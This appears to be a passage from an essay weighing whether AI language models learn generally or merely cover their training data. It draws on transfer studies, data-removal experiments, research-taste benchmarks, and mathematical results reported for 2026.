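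Frieder concludes that this performance came from many complementary choices and not from any single component, which is some evidence against a simple recipe. The note-keeping method would add little to the recipe if it helped with every kind of task, but if each kind of test needed its own method, the recipe would grow with the number of skills.

None of these systems provides the first test in the table, because their developers changed the recipe along with the scale. A company could run that test fairly cheaply by training models of four or five sizes with the same recipe and data, then giving them all a set of new games written after training. How much scores improve with model size would matter more than the best score. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027 with tasks that require inventing new ideas, could be used for the same comparison.

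### Training in one field and testing in another

Tan's and Cheng's teams found weak or inconsistent transfer from RL on mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) found that transfer depended on the training method. They tested more than 20 open reasoning models, and most of those that were good at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. The version trained by RL also improved in other fields, while versions trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general ability.

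If training on mathematics improves a model's performance in other fields, that favours general learning a little, because mathematics practice contains no answers to questions in those fields. But tasks such as coding and science questions also reward careful step-by-step work, so a model could improve at them by learning one broad habit. A more convincing study would have to include tasks less related to mathematics, such as editing an essay or negotiating a price, and show that transfer increases with model size. Tan and colleagues' larger models got worse at logic puzzles after training on mathematics, the opposite of what we would expect from general learning.

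### Removing a skill from the training data

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out something close to the removal test in *Deep Ignorance*, although their aim was safety. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities. When the researchers then trained the models on the relevant text, the models remained resistant to relearning the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

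A good student who had never studied biology wouldn't need 300 million tokens of it to catch up, which is more text than most people read in a lifetime. The result therefore suggests coverage, though two things weaken that evidence. First, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so they learned from it much more readily there than from further training. Second, much of what the filter removed was factual, and even a perfect general learner can't deduce the properties of a virus from text about other subjects.

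A better test would remove from the training data all material about a skill that a capable learner could work out, such as long division or the rules of chess. Researchers would then count the examples that models of different sizes need to learn it. Removing everything relevant would be difficult. A filter for chess might remove every recorded game but leave novels in which characters discuss their moves. Sutskever told Patel that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data.

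### Models that know only the past

Training a model only on text from before a certain date excludes many later discoveries at once. With a cutoff of 1911, for example, the model couldn't have read about general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few physicists of the time could have found the theory, so a useful test would also include hundreds of smaller discoveries.

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (2026) trained Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers to program. After seeing examples of Python functions in the prompt, it could write some very short ones. For example, given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. It did far worse than a similar model trained on modern text.

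Getting even a few programs right shows that the model could learn something new from a handful of examples. But the changes were small, which also fits the coverage explanation. Errors in scanning and dating old text can also spoil the data or let later knowledge in. And there is far less old text than modern web text, so researchers can't scale this experiment up very far.

A more modern version of this test uses research proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models scientific literature ending in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and compared the proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of later research but did much worse on specific approaches.

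The date limit applied to the literature but may not have applied to the models' training data. Any 2026 work that leaked into training should have helped the models, so leaks can't explain their poor results. The scoring may still be unfair to them, because it gives no credit for a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued.

### How many examples a learner needs

Children hear at most about 100 million words by age 13. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is 10,000 times as many. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make some of the mistakes models make.

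Scale does make models more sample-efficient. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer tokens. But the Chinchilla equation sets a limit on how much size alone can help:

1. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.247 nats, of which 0.163 comes from limited data and the rest from limited size.
2. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it could reach the same total loss with a data term of 0.247.
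3. The data term is proportional to D^(−0.28), so the share of the tokens needed is (0.163 / 0.247)^(1/0.28), or about 23%.

The corrected equation by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 13%. Unlimited parameters would therefore reduce the data needed to reach Chinchilla's loss by a factor of four to eight, while the difference from a child is 10,000-fold. The comparison is rough, since children inherit a great deal from evolution and never learn to predict the whole web. But if people learn more efficiently because they have a better learning method, enlarging the network won't provide that method.

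Changes to the recipe may help more. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, teams trained models on no more than 100 million words. According to the organisers, the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, mainly on tests of grammar and language understanding. Learning grammar evidently takes much less text than large models are usually trained on, though this doesn't make the BabyLM models good at reasoning.

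A model that learns very inefficiently in pretraining can still learn quickly within a task afterwards, much as Amodei suggests when he compares pretraining partly with evolution. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed fewer moves than most people to learn unfamiliar games, with no change to its parameters. The best version of the fifth test would measure learning within a task. Researchers would choose skills at several distances from the training data and count how many examples models of each size need in the prompt to learn them.

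### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Research is a demanding test of sample efficiency, because each experiment costs time and money. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, using eight new, private problems in AI research, such as selecting pretraining data or modelling human preferences. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming in either case. Each run had 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

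Twenty-four recruited experts attempted the problems, at least two on each, and the best human attempt on each problem was the baseline. If an expert's best score took 40 hours of processor time and a model reached it in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

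The best models' multiplier, which reflects how quickly they reached an expert's level, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so the quality of their finished work did not start improving faster.

The results are some evidence of general learning, because the models did well on new problems that had no solutions online. But the problems came from a field that AI companies know better than any other and have strong reasons to train for. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified answers. The 20 models were trained with different recipes, so the trend doesn't show what more compute alone would do.

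Models do worse when they have to decide which research is worth doing. TASTE, a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs the model's score has a standard error of about five points, so it may have done little better than guessing.

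Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar pattern in political economy. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Epoch AI tested models on its own work and also found them weaker on less clearly defined tasks.

A developer can check whether an experiment raised a score, but it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking. The coverage explanation predicts that models will be weak where quick feedback is missing. General learning is also consistent with this weakness, since people too need years of experience to develop good judgment, but it predicts that the gap will narrow even if developers don't build a separate training task for each field.

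### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 were not in the language models' training data. In mathematics, they refute the claim by some critics that these models only repeat or rearrange answers from that data.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed ε above zero, arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs exist for arbitrarily large n. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026) reports that nine outside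 mathematicians verified the proof.

By July, a mathematician using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that take several numbers and return the same number of outputs. A certain determinant measures how such a function stretches space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial function can always undo the first. One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

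In September, OpenAI published its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the idea, though the agents still had to turn it into a complete proof. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force.

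Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge used Anthropic models in the same month to prove a generalised version of the hypothesis. The proof was reported to contain 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Bernhard Riemann proposed the original hypothesis in 1859 to describe where a function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero.

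In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results for roughly 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and most proved or disproved a general statement. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total cost per result was about 11 times higher, which is still cheap for original mathematics.

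In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks the papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could use in many ways once they understand them. One is an algorithm for the Fourier transform that is slightly faster in theory than the standard method, though he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon.

This is strong evidence of general ability within mathematics. No developer could have written a practice task for each of these theorems, because that would have required knowing the proofs. Chollet's description of a model that fetches and applies stored programs fits these results only if combining programs counts as fetching them. In that case, the model hardly differs from how mathematicians work, since most new proofs by people also combine known methods.

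The results are weaker evidence about ability outside mathematics, for three reasons. Developers train models heavily on mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward correct work automatically and models can discard their own mistakes. And a company that needs only one success can let a model fail thousands of times.

Someone might give these discoveries a likelihood of 0.8 if models learn generally and 0.4 if their training only covers mathematics extremely well. A 50% probability of general learning would then rise to 67%, a real increase but much smaller than the one from success on untargeted tasks in the earlier example. Work of the same quality in a field with little special training and no automatic checker would raise that probability much more.

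### What 10,000 agents add

If search explains most of the Navier–Stokes result, it tells us little about what the model had learned. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and a computer can recognise a correct solution. With N independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 10,000 attempts this gives:

| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance with 10,000 attempts |
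|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001% |

Search can therefore make a rare success nearly certain, but it barely helps with problems far beyond the model's ability. Agents that share their findings can do better than this formula predicts, because one agent can build on another's lemma. They can also do worse if they all make the same mistake.

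In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that more agents mainly bring speed. They can finish many tasks sooner, but in the available experiments the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold.

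Comparing tokens with experiments is suggestive but imperfect, because researchers also use tokens for writing, reading and code, and one well-chosen experiment can be worth several poor ones. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his conclusion. Noah Smith, who published the essay, wonders how much the limit matters while the underlying models keep improving.

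Naam's argument counts against running more copies of the same model as a way to turn compute into intelligence. But it also makes the mathematical results harder to dismiss as brute search. If extra agents add little on hard problems, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof must already have been capable of most of the difficult steps. The October results support the same conclusion, since they used too little compute for a team of 10,000 agents.
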